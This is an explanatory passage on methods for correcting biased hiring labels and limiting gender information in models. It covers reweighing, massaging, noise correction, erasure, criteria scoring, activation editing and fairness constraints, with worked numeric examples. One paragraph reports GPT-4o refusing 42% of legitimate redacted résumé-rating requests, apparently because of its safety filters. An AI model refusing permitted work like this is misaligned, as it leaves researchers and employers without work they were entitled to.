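Some strategies collect more data on the group for which the model performs worse. If the labels are biased, these strategies can pick the wrong group. Biased labels can also mislead a developer choosing between strategies. In both datasets, the strategy that looked fairest by the recorded labels could be the least fair by the better ones. An employer can guard against this by measuring the performance gap between groups on a re-labeled sample each time it adds data. If that gap grows while the gap measured with the recorded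 labels shrinks, the problem is the labels and not a shortage of data.

Researchers have paid little attention to collecting better labels. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies of methods that change the data instead of the model. Thirty-five refined existing data, six dealt with collecting new data, and none combined the two. The most common aim, in 23 studies, was to reduce the influence of poor-quality records. Thirteen addressed the quality of labels, but only one discussed acquiring new ones, and it offered no procedure. The review does not compare how well the methods work. It also omits the two methods described at the end of this section, so it undercounts research on biased labels.

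### Changing or dropping suspect labels

An employer that cannot get new labels may try to correct the old ones automatically. Sengamedu and Pham train a model only on the favored group, apply it to the other group, and change negative labels to positive wherever the model predicts positive. An optional second step does the reverse for the favored group. In the running example, a model trained on the men would learn to label qualified people as suitable. Applying it to the women would correct all 60 wrong labels.

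Changing the labels this way assumes that the recruiters judged men correctly and that women and men with equally good CVs are equally likely to be qualified. If the 60 women lacked a required license, all 60 changes would be wrong, and asking the women for the license would reveal the mistake.

On artificial data with known errors, the method corrected 86.7% of the biased labels, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. It also wrongly changed slightly more of the correct labels. On real datasets, Sengamedu and Pham could show only that selection rates became more equal, which would also happen if the changes were wrong.

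#### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, change labels in both groups, a method they call massaging. They train a model to rank everyone by their chance of a positive label. They then change the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group to positive, and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in the favored group to negative. The number of changes in each group is

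> gap in positive rates × women × men / total = 0.12 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 30

Afterwards, 170 women and 170 men have the label "suitable". If the CVs show who is qualified, the 30 changes to women's labels are correct, but the 30 changes to men's labels are wrong. The labels are still 94% correct, and the errors are now split equally between women and men. A model trained on them would give qualified women and qualified men the same 85% chance of being labelled suitable, provided nothing in the CVs distinguishes the 30 men from other qualified men.

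The massaged labels look 6 percentage points less accurate when measured against the recruiters' labels, but they are no less accurate when measured against the target. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that accuracy is a debatable measure when the labels come from a biased process, but they use it because the alternatives require assumptions about whose labels are wrong.

Massaging relies on strong assumptions: that women and men are equally qualified, that the overall number of positive labels is correct, and that the errors are among borderline cases. If the men whose labels it changes to negative pass the work test as often as other accepted men, their original labels were probably right. Rounding also matters in small datasets. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, an online textbook chapter, gives a ten-person example in which the formula produces 1.4 changes per group. Rounding up to 2 turns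 a disadvantage for noncitizens into an advantage, leaving 75% of them with positive labels, compared with 50% of citizens.

#### Dropping labels

Dropping the suspect labels is more cautious than reversing them. Confident learning can flag the 60 misjudged women when CVs reveal gender and ability. If the employer removed these women from the data, the remaining 140 qualified women would all be labelled "suitable", and a model could learn to treat qualified women and men alike. If the CVs revealed little about ability, removing the 60 women would help much less, because only 32% of the remaining women would be labelled "suitable", compared with 40% of the men.

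Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, choose training cases as the model learns. In simplified form, they give each case a score:

> usefulness = error of the model in training − α × error of a pre-trained reference model

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the reference model. A qualified woman marked "unsuitable" gets a low score if the reference model strongly disagrees with her label, so training tends to skip her example. The method doesn't need a set of clean labels, but it needs a reference model that is fairer than the recruiters. Because pre-trained models can be biased too, Zhang and colleagues add a further correction. They tested the method on images.

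Their derivation also assumes that fair labels do not depend on the group, which they call an idealized condition. For CVs, the natural reference would be a language model, but many language models favor one gender. An employer should compare the rejected cases with a re-labeled sample to check whether the method adds bias by dropping correct labels more often for one gender.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders also developed a method that leaves every label as it is. Reweighing makes some people count for more in training and others for less, so that a positive label is equally common in both groups. Each person's weight is

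> weight = expected number / actual number

The expected number is how many people would have that combination of gender and label if the two were unrelated. For women marked "suitable", it is 500 × 340 / 1,000 = 170.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women marked "suitable" | 140 | 170 | 1.21 |
| Men marked "suitable" | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| Women marked "unsuitable" | 360 | 330 | 0.92 |
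| Men marked "unsuitable" | 300 | 330 | 1.10 |

After weighting, 34% of women and 34% of men have a positive label. Both rates are below the true 40% because reweighing preserves the overall share of positive labels, so it does not restore the 60 missing ones. This shortfall matters little if the employer fills a fixed number of interview slots, but it can matter if the employer selects everyone above a cut-off.

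How much reweighing helps depends on what the CVs reveal. If they reveal gender but nothing about ability, the model's predictions change from 28% for women and 40% for men to 34% for both. If they clearly show both gender and ability, the prediction for a qualified woman is the weighted share of qualified women marked "suitable". The weighted counts are 170 "suitable" and 55 "unsuitable", so the prediction rises only from 70% to 76%. The prediction for qualified men stays at 100%, so a paired test would still show a gap of 24 percentage points. With 200 interview slots, the employer would still select only men.

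The experiments also suggest that equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal outputs. On Adult and two other datasets, massaging and preferential sampling generally balanced accuracy and equal selection rates better than reweighing did. Preferential sampling duplicates or removes the records of borderline people instead of giving everyone in a category the same weight. It reduced a decision tree's gap in selection rates on Adult from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

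Reweighing is easy to apply, and the software toolkit AIF360 includes it. It requires each past applicant's gender, but the finished model does not need the gender of new applicants. The method assumes that women and men are equally qualified overall. If a work test finds different shares of qualified women and men, the weights remove a real difference as well as any bias.

### Weighting until the predictions are equal

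Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a model of the biased labeler. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, such as equal positive rates, and that the labeler's recorded labels violate it by some amount but are otherwise as close to the true labels as possible. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

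For one disadvantaged group and equal positive rates, this leads to a simple relationship:

> true odds of a positive label = recorded odds × a constant for the group

The constant is the same for everyone in the group, so suitable weights can undo the bias. Since nobody knows the constant in advance, the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights, and set a coefficient λ to 0 for each protected group.
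2. Subtract the average prediction for all applicants from the group's average prediction. If the CVs reveal only gender, this gives 28% − 34% = −6 points for women.
3. Subtract a fixed multiple of that difference from λ. Here λ rises, because women's predictions are too low.
4. Compute w = e^λ. Give people in the group a weight of w / (1 + w) if their label is positive and 1 / (1 + w) if it is negative. Everyone outside the listed groups has w = 1.
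5. Retrain the model with these weights and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Unlike reweighing, the algorithm responds to the model's predictions. If the CVs show both gender and ability, it keeps raising the weight of women marked "suitable". When w reaches 9, the prediction for a qualified woman is 95%, compared with 76% after reweighing.

The result also depends on which groups the employer lists. If the CVs reveal only gender and the employer lists only women, the women's predictions rise to 40%, the same as the men's. If the employer lists both women and men, the algorithm also lowers the men's predictions, and both groups end near 34%. Listing only women is right here because the recruiters judged the men correctly, but the employer can't tell that from the files.

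On the Adult dataset, the method reduced the violation of equal positive rates from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. Jiang and Nachum measured these errors against the recorded labels, so the error rates do not show whether the model came closer to the truth. They also tested the method on handwritten digits, where the correct labels were known. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. Accuracy on the correct labels was 88.2% without correction, 96.2% with it and 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. An employer would rarely know the true rate.

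If women and men really are unequally qualified and the CVs show it clearly, the weights may keep growing while the gap hardly moves. That is a reason to stop and check the assumption of equal rates. Reviewers can check the assumption about the labeler by looking at the errors in a re-labeled sample. A labeler who tries to be accurate makes mistakes mainly about borderline people and never about someone who is certainly qualified. The recruiters in the running example do not fit this description, because they rejected women whose CVs clearly showed they were qualified.

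### Correcting for different error rates

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, assume instead that labelers make random mistakes at rates that depend only on a person's group and true label. Let *m* be the share of a group's qualified people whom the recruiters mark "unsuitable", and *f* the share of its unqualified people whom they mark "suitable". The method replaces the usual training error for each person with a corrected one:

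> marked "suitable": [(1 − f) × error if suitable − m × error if unsuitable] / (1 − m − f)
>
> marked "unsuitable": [(1 − m) × error if unsuitable − f × error if suitable] / (1 − m − f)

"Error if suitable" means the error the model's prediction would have if the correct label were "suitable". For women in the running example, *m* is 0.3 and *f* is 0, so each woman marked "suitable" counts as 1.43 suitable women minus 0.43 unsuitable ones. Each woman marked "unsuitable" counts as one unsuitable woman. The 140 qualified women marked "suitable" contribute 200 suitable women and −60 unsuitable ones. The −60 cancels the 60 qualified women marked "unsuitable", so the model learns from 200 suitable women, as it would if the labels were correct.

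The correction requires the right error rates, but not equal numbers of qualified women and men or a correct overall positive rate. Suppose the CVs reveal only gender. The corrected prediction for every woman is then 28% / (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of qualified women the recruiters missed. The right value of *m*, 30%, gives a prediction of 40%, the same as for men. If the employer instead assumes that the recruiters missed half the qualified women, the prediction is 56%, and the correction turns a 12-point gap against women into a 16-point gap against men. The re-labeled sample described earlier put *m* between 21% and 37%, which gives predictions between 36% and 44%.

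Wang and colleagues tested the correction on datasets to which they had added many errors, while also constraining the models to have similar error rates in each group. On Adult, the largest difference between women and men in true or false positive rates was 8.4 percentage points without the correction and 1.5 with it. On the German credit data, the correction increased the difference from 2.7 to 11.8 points, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. They suggest that the dataset was too small; it has only 1,000 records, the same number as the employer in the running example.

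When the error rates are unknown, the researchers estimate them with confident learning. When they applied the whole procedure to the Adult dataset without adding any errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%, and the difference between women and men rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points. This is what one would expect if the method changed accurate labels, which Wang and colleagues warn could increase inequality. It doesn't prove that the correction was wrong, because the original labels may contain errors.

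A second version of the method, group peer loss, needs only the sum of the two error rates for each group when positive and negative labels are equally common. It subtracts the model's error on randomly mismatched pairs of people and labels, so always predicting the most common label gives no advantage. It did better on the German credit data, with a difference of 1.6 points using estimated error rates.

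Assuming random mistakes gives very different results for strong candidates than Jiang and Nachum's assumption does. The table compares the chance that recruiters mark a woman "suitable" if their bias halves her odds with the chance if they miss 30% of qualified women at random.

| True chance that she is qualified | Odds halved | 30% missed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 35% |
| 90% | 82% | 63% |
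| 100% | 100% | 70% |

An employer can partly test the second pattern in its own files. If recruiters miss 30% of qualified women at random and never accept an unqualified one, no group of women with similar CVs should have a true acceptance rate above 70%. If recruiters accepted 90% of a large group of women with excellent CVs, they missed at most 10% of the qualified women in it. Assuming a 30% miss rate for all women would then overcorrect for this group and probably undercorrect for borderline candidates. Re-labeling a sample of both strong and borderline candidates would show how much the error rate varies.

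## Removing gender information from inputs and representations

An employer that cannot correct its labels can instead limit the information about gender in its inputs. In the running example, hiding gender completely would give every qualified applicant the same prediction, even though the labels would be just as wrong as before. If the employer then filled its 200 interview slots at random from those applicants, about 100 would go to women instead of none. However, it is difficult to hide gender without also hiding who is qualified.

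### Dropping an input

Developers often give a model every input they have, because extra information usually improves predictions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can backfire when the label departs systematically from the target. They give a rule for dropping an input Z, where X stands for all the other inputs:

> drop Z if Cov(label, Z | X) and Cov(target, Z | X) have opposite signs

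The model will predict the target better without Z if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, a higher Z goes with a higher label but a lower target, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with Z.

The main example is a model that predicts rearrest to estimate the risk of reoffending. Suppose police make an arrest for one in two offenses in a heavily policed neighborhood and one in four elsewhere, and that the average person in the data commits six offenses a year in either place. One person in each place has two past arrests, and next year each person's number of offenses moves halfway back towards the average.

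| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offenses behind those arrests | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offenses next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

People in the heavily policed neighborhood have more future arrests but fewer future offenses. A model that uses the neighborhood to predict arrests therefore wrongly ranks the one of these two people who lives there as more likely to offend, while a model without it rates them equally.

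The theorem also covers an input that is linked to the label but not to the target, as gender is among qualified applicants in the running example. Hiding gender there raises the average squared error against the recruiters' labels from 0.105 to 0.128, but lowers the error against the target from 0.045 to 0.023. A developer who measured error only against the recruiters' labels would therefore put gender back in.

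The employer's files do not show the link with the target, so the employer has to measure it on a sample with better labels or make an assumption about it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests and simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighborhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. When the two signs agree, the rule does not apply, and dropping the input might still help.

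The researchers had better labels for the health-care case described earlier, in which an algorithm predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need. They trained two models to predict future costs, one using 150 input variables and the other using the 128 that remained after removing demographics and past costs. However many patients the program enrolled, the second model found more of those who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients.

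### Adjusting an input

Dropping an input loses any information it contains about the target. Sharma suggests changing the input instead. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps a lender predict repayment, but a 40-year history also shows that the applicant is at least in their late fifties. If the lender caps the recorded length, the input reveals less about age and remains somewhat useful for predicting repayment.

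Sharma's general method computes a correction for each person from the other inputs and adds it to the revealing one. Training chooses the corrections that minimize

> (highest share of the protected group in any region of the adjusted input)² + λ × average squared correction

The first term is a smoothed version of Sharma's local test. A larger λ keeps the input closer to its original values. The developer needs the protected attribute for training, but not for new applicants.

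Sharma tried this on California income records in which a low level of education partly revealed whether someone belonged to a racial category that made up about 12% of the people in the data. The last column shows how much each version of the education input improved the income model compared with dropping education.

| Education input | Highest share of the group in any region | AUC gained over dropping it |
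|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted (λ = 0.05) | 16.1% | 0.0079 |

The adjustment kept about three-quarters of the benefit and hid much more than the noise did. But the income model also receives the inputs that determine the correction, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it, recovering the original input. The adjustment therefore limits what education reveals alone, but may not limit what all the inputs reveal together. Sharma acknowledges that inputs that pass the test separately can still reveal a group jointly, and does not claim that an adjusted input satisfies discrimination law. Anyone who uses the method should afterwards check for this by training a classifier to predict the attribute from all the inputs.

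### Redacting names and pronouns

The obvious way to remove gender information from text is to delete the signals of gender before the model reads it. Isley and colleagues did this for the master's program applications. They used one language model to mark every name and gendered word that referred to the applicant, and a second to look for any the first had missed. They then replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and names with a neutral placeholder.

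A classifier could still predict gender from the redacted materials with an AUC of 81.3%, compared with 99.6% for the originals. The remaining text differed between women and men in ways too subtle to mark and delete.

After names and pronouns are removed, the rest of a CV can still reveal enough about gender to pass on label bias. If the rest of a qualified woman's CV implies a 30% probability that she is a man, and the rest of a qualified man's CV implies 70%, a model trained on the recruiters' labels would predict 79% for her and 91% for him. This model would always pass a paired test that changes only names and pronouns, because it never sees them. It is more useful to test how well a classifier can predict gender from the remaining text.

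### Averaging over both gender versions

Another approach leaves the signals in and scores each application twice:

> averaged score = w × score of male version + (1 − w) × score of female version

The weight w is the same for everyone. If the CVs in the running example reveal gender only through names and pronouns, the male version of a qualified applicant's CV gets 100% and the female version gets 70%. If w is one half, every qualified applicant gets 85%, the same as if the CVs had not revealed gender. The model again passes the paired test by construction.

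However, averaging removes any difference between the two versions, including one that made the scores more accurate. Before Isley and colleagues added bias to the labels, their model scored female versions 0.64 points higher than male ones, probably because gender signals stood in for qualifications that the officers valued but the text representation missed. Averaging with equal weights lowers each woman's score by about 0.32 points and raises each man's by about the same amount, so the women lose credit for those qualifications.

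### Erasing gender from a representation

A model makes its prediction about an applicant from a list of numbers, so a developer can also remove gender information by editing those numbers. Linear erasure treats each applicant's list as a point in space and removes the direction in which women and men differ. Unlike adversarial training, which the next section describes, it edits a representation the model has already learned.

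A representation with two numbers per applicant might average (5, 5) for men and (1, 2) for women. The line from the women's average to the men's then runs 4 units along the first axis and 3 along the second. Each applicant's position along that line is 0.8 × first number + 0.6 × second number, and their position perpendicular to it is −0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number.

| | Two numbers | Position along the line | Position across it |
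|---|---|---|---|
| Average man | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| Average woman | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| One particular man | (6, 7) | 9 | 2 |
| One particular woman | (0, 2.5) | 1.5 | 2 |

Projection removes the position along the line and keeps the position perpendicular to it. This makes the averages for women and men equal and the two applicants identical. If the first column had also contained information about their ability, projection would have removed that too.

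*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until no new classifier does better than guessing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that deleting just one direction, the difference between the group averages, was about as effective as 35 of these rounds at stopping linear classifiers from predicting gender, and changed the rest of the representation less.

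Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one projection can be enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same average representation. Their method, also called LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible average change:

> edited x = x − W⁺ P W (x − average x)

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this amounts to replacing each person's position along the line with the position predicted from the rest of their representation. Plain projection also discards that predictable part.

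#### How the information comes back

These guarantees apply only to linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from numerical representations of words with strongly male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. In the two-number example, if men were spread widely across the line and women were clustered near its middle, a model that can recognize a cluster could still infer gender even though the averages were equal.

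Even linear models can regain some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions:

| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with a newly fitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

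Fitting a new classifier to the erased representations, as most developers would, undid two-thirds of the reduction. One likely reason is that men's and women's averages can be equal overall but still differ among nurses or among surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem, and in some experiments they fitted each round's classifier to people from a single profession.

Erasure involves a harder tradeoff when qualification rates differ between groups. In the earlier nursing example, 50 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men were qualified. Suppose one number in the representation averages 10 for qualified applicants and 0 for unqualified ones, whatever their gender. Women then average 5 and men 2, and linear erasure must make these averages equal. It can remove the number, which loses the information about who is qualified, or raise men by 3 points relative to women, which puts a qualified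 man above an equally qualified woman.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no attribute are linked, no edit can equalize the groups' averages both overall and among people with the same label, unless it removes all linear information about the label. They applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, and in every model the erased attribute stayed readable among photographs with the same label. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube stayed readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

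One proposed version of LEACE equalizes averages only among people with the same label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. It deliberately keeps any information about the attribute that can be inferred from the label. This makes sense when the label is a correct diagnosis, but with the recruiters' labels it would preserve the recruiters' bias as if it were legitimate information.

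### Scoring applications on explicit criteria

All these methods start with the full application and try to remove gender from it. Isley and colleagues instead propose including only the information that decision-makers want to consider. They drew up 396 criteria with the program's admissions staff and had a language model score each applicant on them. Of these criteria, 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in calculus), 39 from recommendation letters (such as the strength of the endorsement), and 22 from essays and résumés. When an early version of the model produced results that differed sharply from the admissions officers' judgments, the researchers looked for considerations they had left out.

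They then compared this approach with the others by adding bias in favor of men to the officers' scores, as in the earlier experiment, and admitting the top 20% of applicants.

| What the model predicts from | AUC for gender | Gap in the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the full text | 99.6% | Grows with the label bias |
| Representation of the redacted text | 81.3% | Negligible, by construction |
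| Both gender versions, averaged | Not applicable | Negligible, by construction |
| Representation made uncorrelated with gender | Not reported | Moderate |
| 396 criteria | 61.7% | Almost none |

At every level of added bias, the criteria produced the class that was strongest by the officers' original scores and most balanced by gender. Averaging generally came second, but its class had substantially fewer women and was much less academically prepared.

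Making the representation uncorrelated with gender also produced a weaker admitted class. Isley and colleagues point out that if a representation contained no information about gender, women's share of those admitted would have to match their share of applicants, whatever their qualifications. In the nursing example, an employer with 70 jobs would hire 35 women and 35 men, although 50 women and only 20 men were qualified. At least 15 qualified women would lose out to unqualified men. In practice, erasure is incomplete, but it still shifts selection toward matching applicant shares. They add that erasure might itself count as illegal gender balancing.

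A model given both the criteria and the text representation predicted the biased labels more accurately than a model given only the criteria, but it predicted the officers' original scores less accurately. The rule for dropping inputs is based on this pattern. Once the criteria cover what the officers care about, the rest of the text mainly helps the model predict the bias.

#### How far the comparison goes

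The study covers one master's program, and the researchers added the bias themselves. The test also somewhat favors the criteria, because the researchers derived them from the guide that officers use to assign scores, then judged each method by those scores. A separate check on enrolled students used first-year grades in quantitative courses instead, and the criteria again selected better students than the text representation did. The criteria also did well when judged by applicants' earlier grades and admission test scores, but did not come first on every measure.

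The criteria can also be biased. In the test described earlier, they included the applicant's subject, so the model could learn to overvalue certain degrees. When that bias was strong enough, it chose a weaker class than the model that used the full text, though it still admitted more women. An employer that lists "no gaps in employment" as a criterion would create a similar disadvantage, and hiding names would not remove it.

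The language model's scores on the criteria could depend on gender. Most barely changed when the researchers swapped the signals of gender, but some shifted detectably, and the researchers tried only one scoring procedure. A short list of inputs is also not a safe substitute for a complete one, because using a random tenth of the inputs produced a weaker admitted class, even though the paired-test gap stayed near zero.

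### Hiding names from a language model

An employer that has a language model rate CVs directly has no training labels to work around, but it can still redact gender information. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared redaction with an instruction to ignore gender. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 female and 12 male first names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, rated the candidates from 1 to 10 in Japanese.

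Without any intervention, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with identical résumés. Instructing the models to disregard names and gender completely, and not to infer one from the other, made no statistically significant difference. This matches the earlier findings on neutrality prompts, though the researchers tried only one wording. Automatically replacing the names removed almost the whole gap.

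The second result was inevitable because the female and male versions differed only in the name, so redaction made the prompts identical. It confirms that the models were reacting to names, but it doesn't show how they would treat real applications, in which women's and men's careers and wording also differ. Even with identical prompts and the least random setting, about 17% of the paired scores differed, so it helps to measure random variation first.

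Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a placeholder for a private person replaced the name, apparently because of its safety training or filters. The researchers therefore had to leave the model out of the redaction results. Before relying on redaction, an employer should measure how often the model refuses redacted requests, and could try a plainer substitute such as "the candidate".

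### Editing a language model's internal representations

A language model can infer gender or race from details that redaction leaves in. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, therefore edit the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. The method resembles linear erasure:

1. Run the model on invented texts that differ in the gender or race of the person described, and average its internal numbers for each group.
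2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Whenever the model processes a CV, move its internal numbers to that midpoint, in every layer and at every word:

> edited v = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

In the two-number example, where the average man is at 7 and the average woman at 2, everyone would move to the midpoint, 4.5. Moving everyone to zero instead worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

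Karvonen and Marks tested four open models with real résumés and prompts that told the models not to discriminate. In simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Editing the models' internal representations reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test setting, and usually to below 1. The gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.

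The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and hinted at race only through a college alumni group. For example, some candidates belonged to a group from Howard, a historically Black university, and others to one from Georgetown. The researchers had found the direction for race using explicit signals in unrelated texts, so this result suggests that the models represent stated and inferred race in similar ways.

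The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

Such an edit requires running the model on one's own computers, so employers that use GPT or Claude through the developer's service cannot make it. The four models are much weaker than current ones, and most of the test prompts had no detailed job description. The tests changed only names and similar signals, so they do not show whether an edited model still marks down candidates for career breaks or part-time work.

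## Fairness constraints in training and adjusted thresholds

An employer can also leave its labels and inputs alone and require the model's decisions to satisfy a fairness measure. It can build this requirement into training or adjust the cut-offs afterwards. Both approaches usually rely on the recorded labels, so an employer with biased labels needs to know whether enforcing the measure with those labels brings the model's decisions closer to the correct ones.

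The running example is too mild to show this, because a model with a 50% cut-off selects every qualified woman anyway. Suppose instead that the recruiters marked 120 of the 200 qualified women "unsuitable" at random and judged everyone else correctly, and that the CVs show each applicant's gender and whether they are qualified. Each qualified woman then has a 40% chance of being labelled "suitable", so the model that best matches the recorded labels rejects all 200. It selects every man marked "suitable" and none of the 80 women marked "suitable", so its equal opportunity gap, measured against the recorded labels, is 100 percentage points.

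### Adding a penalty

The simplest way to build fairness into training is to minimize

> training error + λ × gap between women and men

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much error to accept for a smaller gap. In the harsher example, a model that rejects the qualified women gets 80 of the 1,000 labels wrong and leaves a gap of 1, for a total of 0.08 + λ. A model that selects them gets 120 labels wrong and closes the gap, for a total of 0.12. Training therefore produces the second model once λ exceeds 0.04.

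Training adjusts a model's weights gradually, so a count of yes-or-no decisions is hard to use as a penalty because it changes in jumps. Developers therefore often penalize a smoother measure, such as the correlation between gender and the model's score. A model can satisfy this weaker condition and still select women and men at different rates.

### Reducing the problem to reweighted training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems in which some people count for more than others. The method works with any training procedure that accepts weights. In simplified form, it enforces equal true positive rates as follows:

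1. Train a model with equal weights. In the example, it selects 0% of the women marked "suitable" and 100% of the men marked "suitable".
2. Because the women's rate is lower, add a bonus δ for selecting a woman marked "suitable" and a charge for selecting a man marked "suitable". The charge is 0.4 × δ, since 200 men but only 80 women have that label. This gives each of these women a weight of 1 + δ and each of these men a weight of 1 − 0.4 × δ.
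3. Retrain the model with the new weights and measure the two rates again.
4. Raise or lower δ according to the remaining gap, and repeat until further changes would make almost no difference.

With δ = 0.6, the 80 women marked "suitable" count as 128. This outweighs the 120 qualified women marked "unsuitable", so the model selects all 200 women. The men marked "suitable" count for only 0.76 each, but the model still selects them because no qualified man is marked "unsuitable".

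The full method keeps the models from every round and draws one at random for each applicant. The mixture can combine accuracy and fairness better than any single model, but two identical applications may get different decisions. An employer that finds this unacceptable can train one model for each of several values of δ and choose one. This works well for two groups. With four groups defined by gender and race, the search must cover three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

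The employer also sets how large a violation to allow. The software compares each group with the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the limit, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes. A limit of 5 percentage points allows a gap of up to 10.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult and three other datasets. Almost every method they compared reduced the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on Dutch census data. Their method generally matched or beat reweighing, massaging and adjusted cut-offs. They measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so these results do not show which method's predictions were closest to the truth.

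### Training against a second model

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict gender from the first model's output. The first model is trained to predict the label while making the adversary's predictions worse. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the fairness measure depends on the adversary's inputs and training data. If the adversary receives only the output, the goal is demographic parity. If it also receives the recorded label, the output helps it only when it contains information about gender that the label doesn't, so the goal is equalized odds. If the adversary is trained only on people with positive labels, the goal is equal opportunity.

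At each step, the first model's weights move in the direction opposite to

> g − (part of g that lies along h) − α × h

Here g is the direction in which the first model's prediction error rises fastest, and h is the corresponding direction for the adversary's error. Removing the part of g along h stops improvements in prediction from helping the adversary. The last term increases the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly.

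Zhang and colleagues trained a model for equalized odds on the Adult income records:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The new model correctly identified two more high-earning women and 222 fewer high-earning men, so the true positive rates became similar almost entirely because the model did worse for men.

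A model whose output doesn't reveal gender may still use gender to produce that output. In a small artificial example, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a person's group, coded 0 or 1, and a measurement that tended to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, so the model lowered the scores of people in group 1 to offset their higher measurements. A paired test on this model would show a bias against group 1.

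Zhang and colleagues call the training "hard to get right and often touchy". Their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until the researchers increased α gradually. Their proof that the method works assumes that training converges and that the adversary is strong enough, so an employer should measure the finished model's error rates instead of relying on the proof.

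### Adjusting the cut-offs after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model as it is and change how the employer uses its scores. Suppose a different model gives the following scores to 500 women and 500 men, with 200 qualified people in each group and correct labels:

| Score | Qualified women | Unqualified women | Qualified men | Unqualified men |
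|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 75 |
| 20 | 40 | 180 | 10 | 135 |

With a cut-off of 60 for everyone, the employer selects 100 of the 200 qualified women (50%) and 160 of the 200 qualified men (80%). Lowering the women's cut-off to 40 adds 60 qualified women, which raises their rate to 80%, but it also adds 80 unqualified women. Raising the men's cut-off to 80 instead would make both rates 50%. The employer can compare these pairs of cut-offs and choose the pair whose mistakes harm it least.

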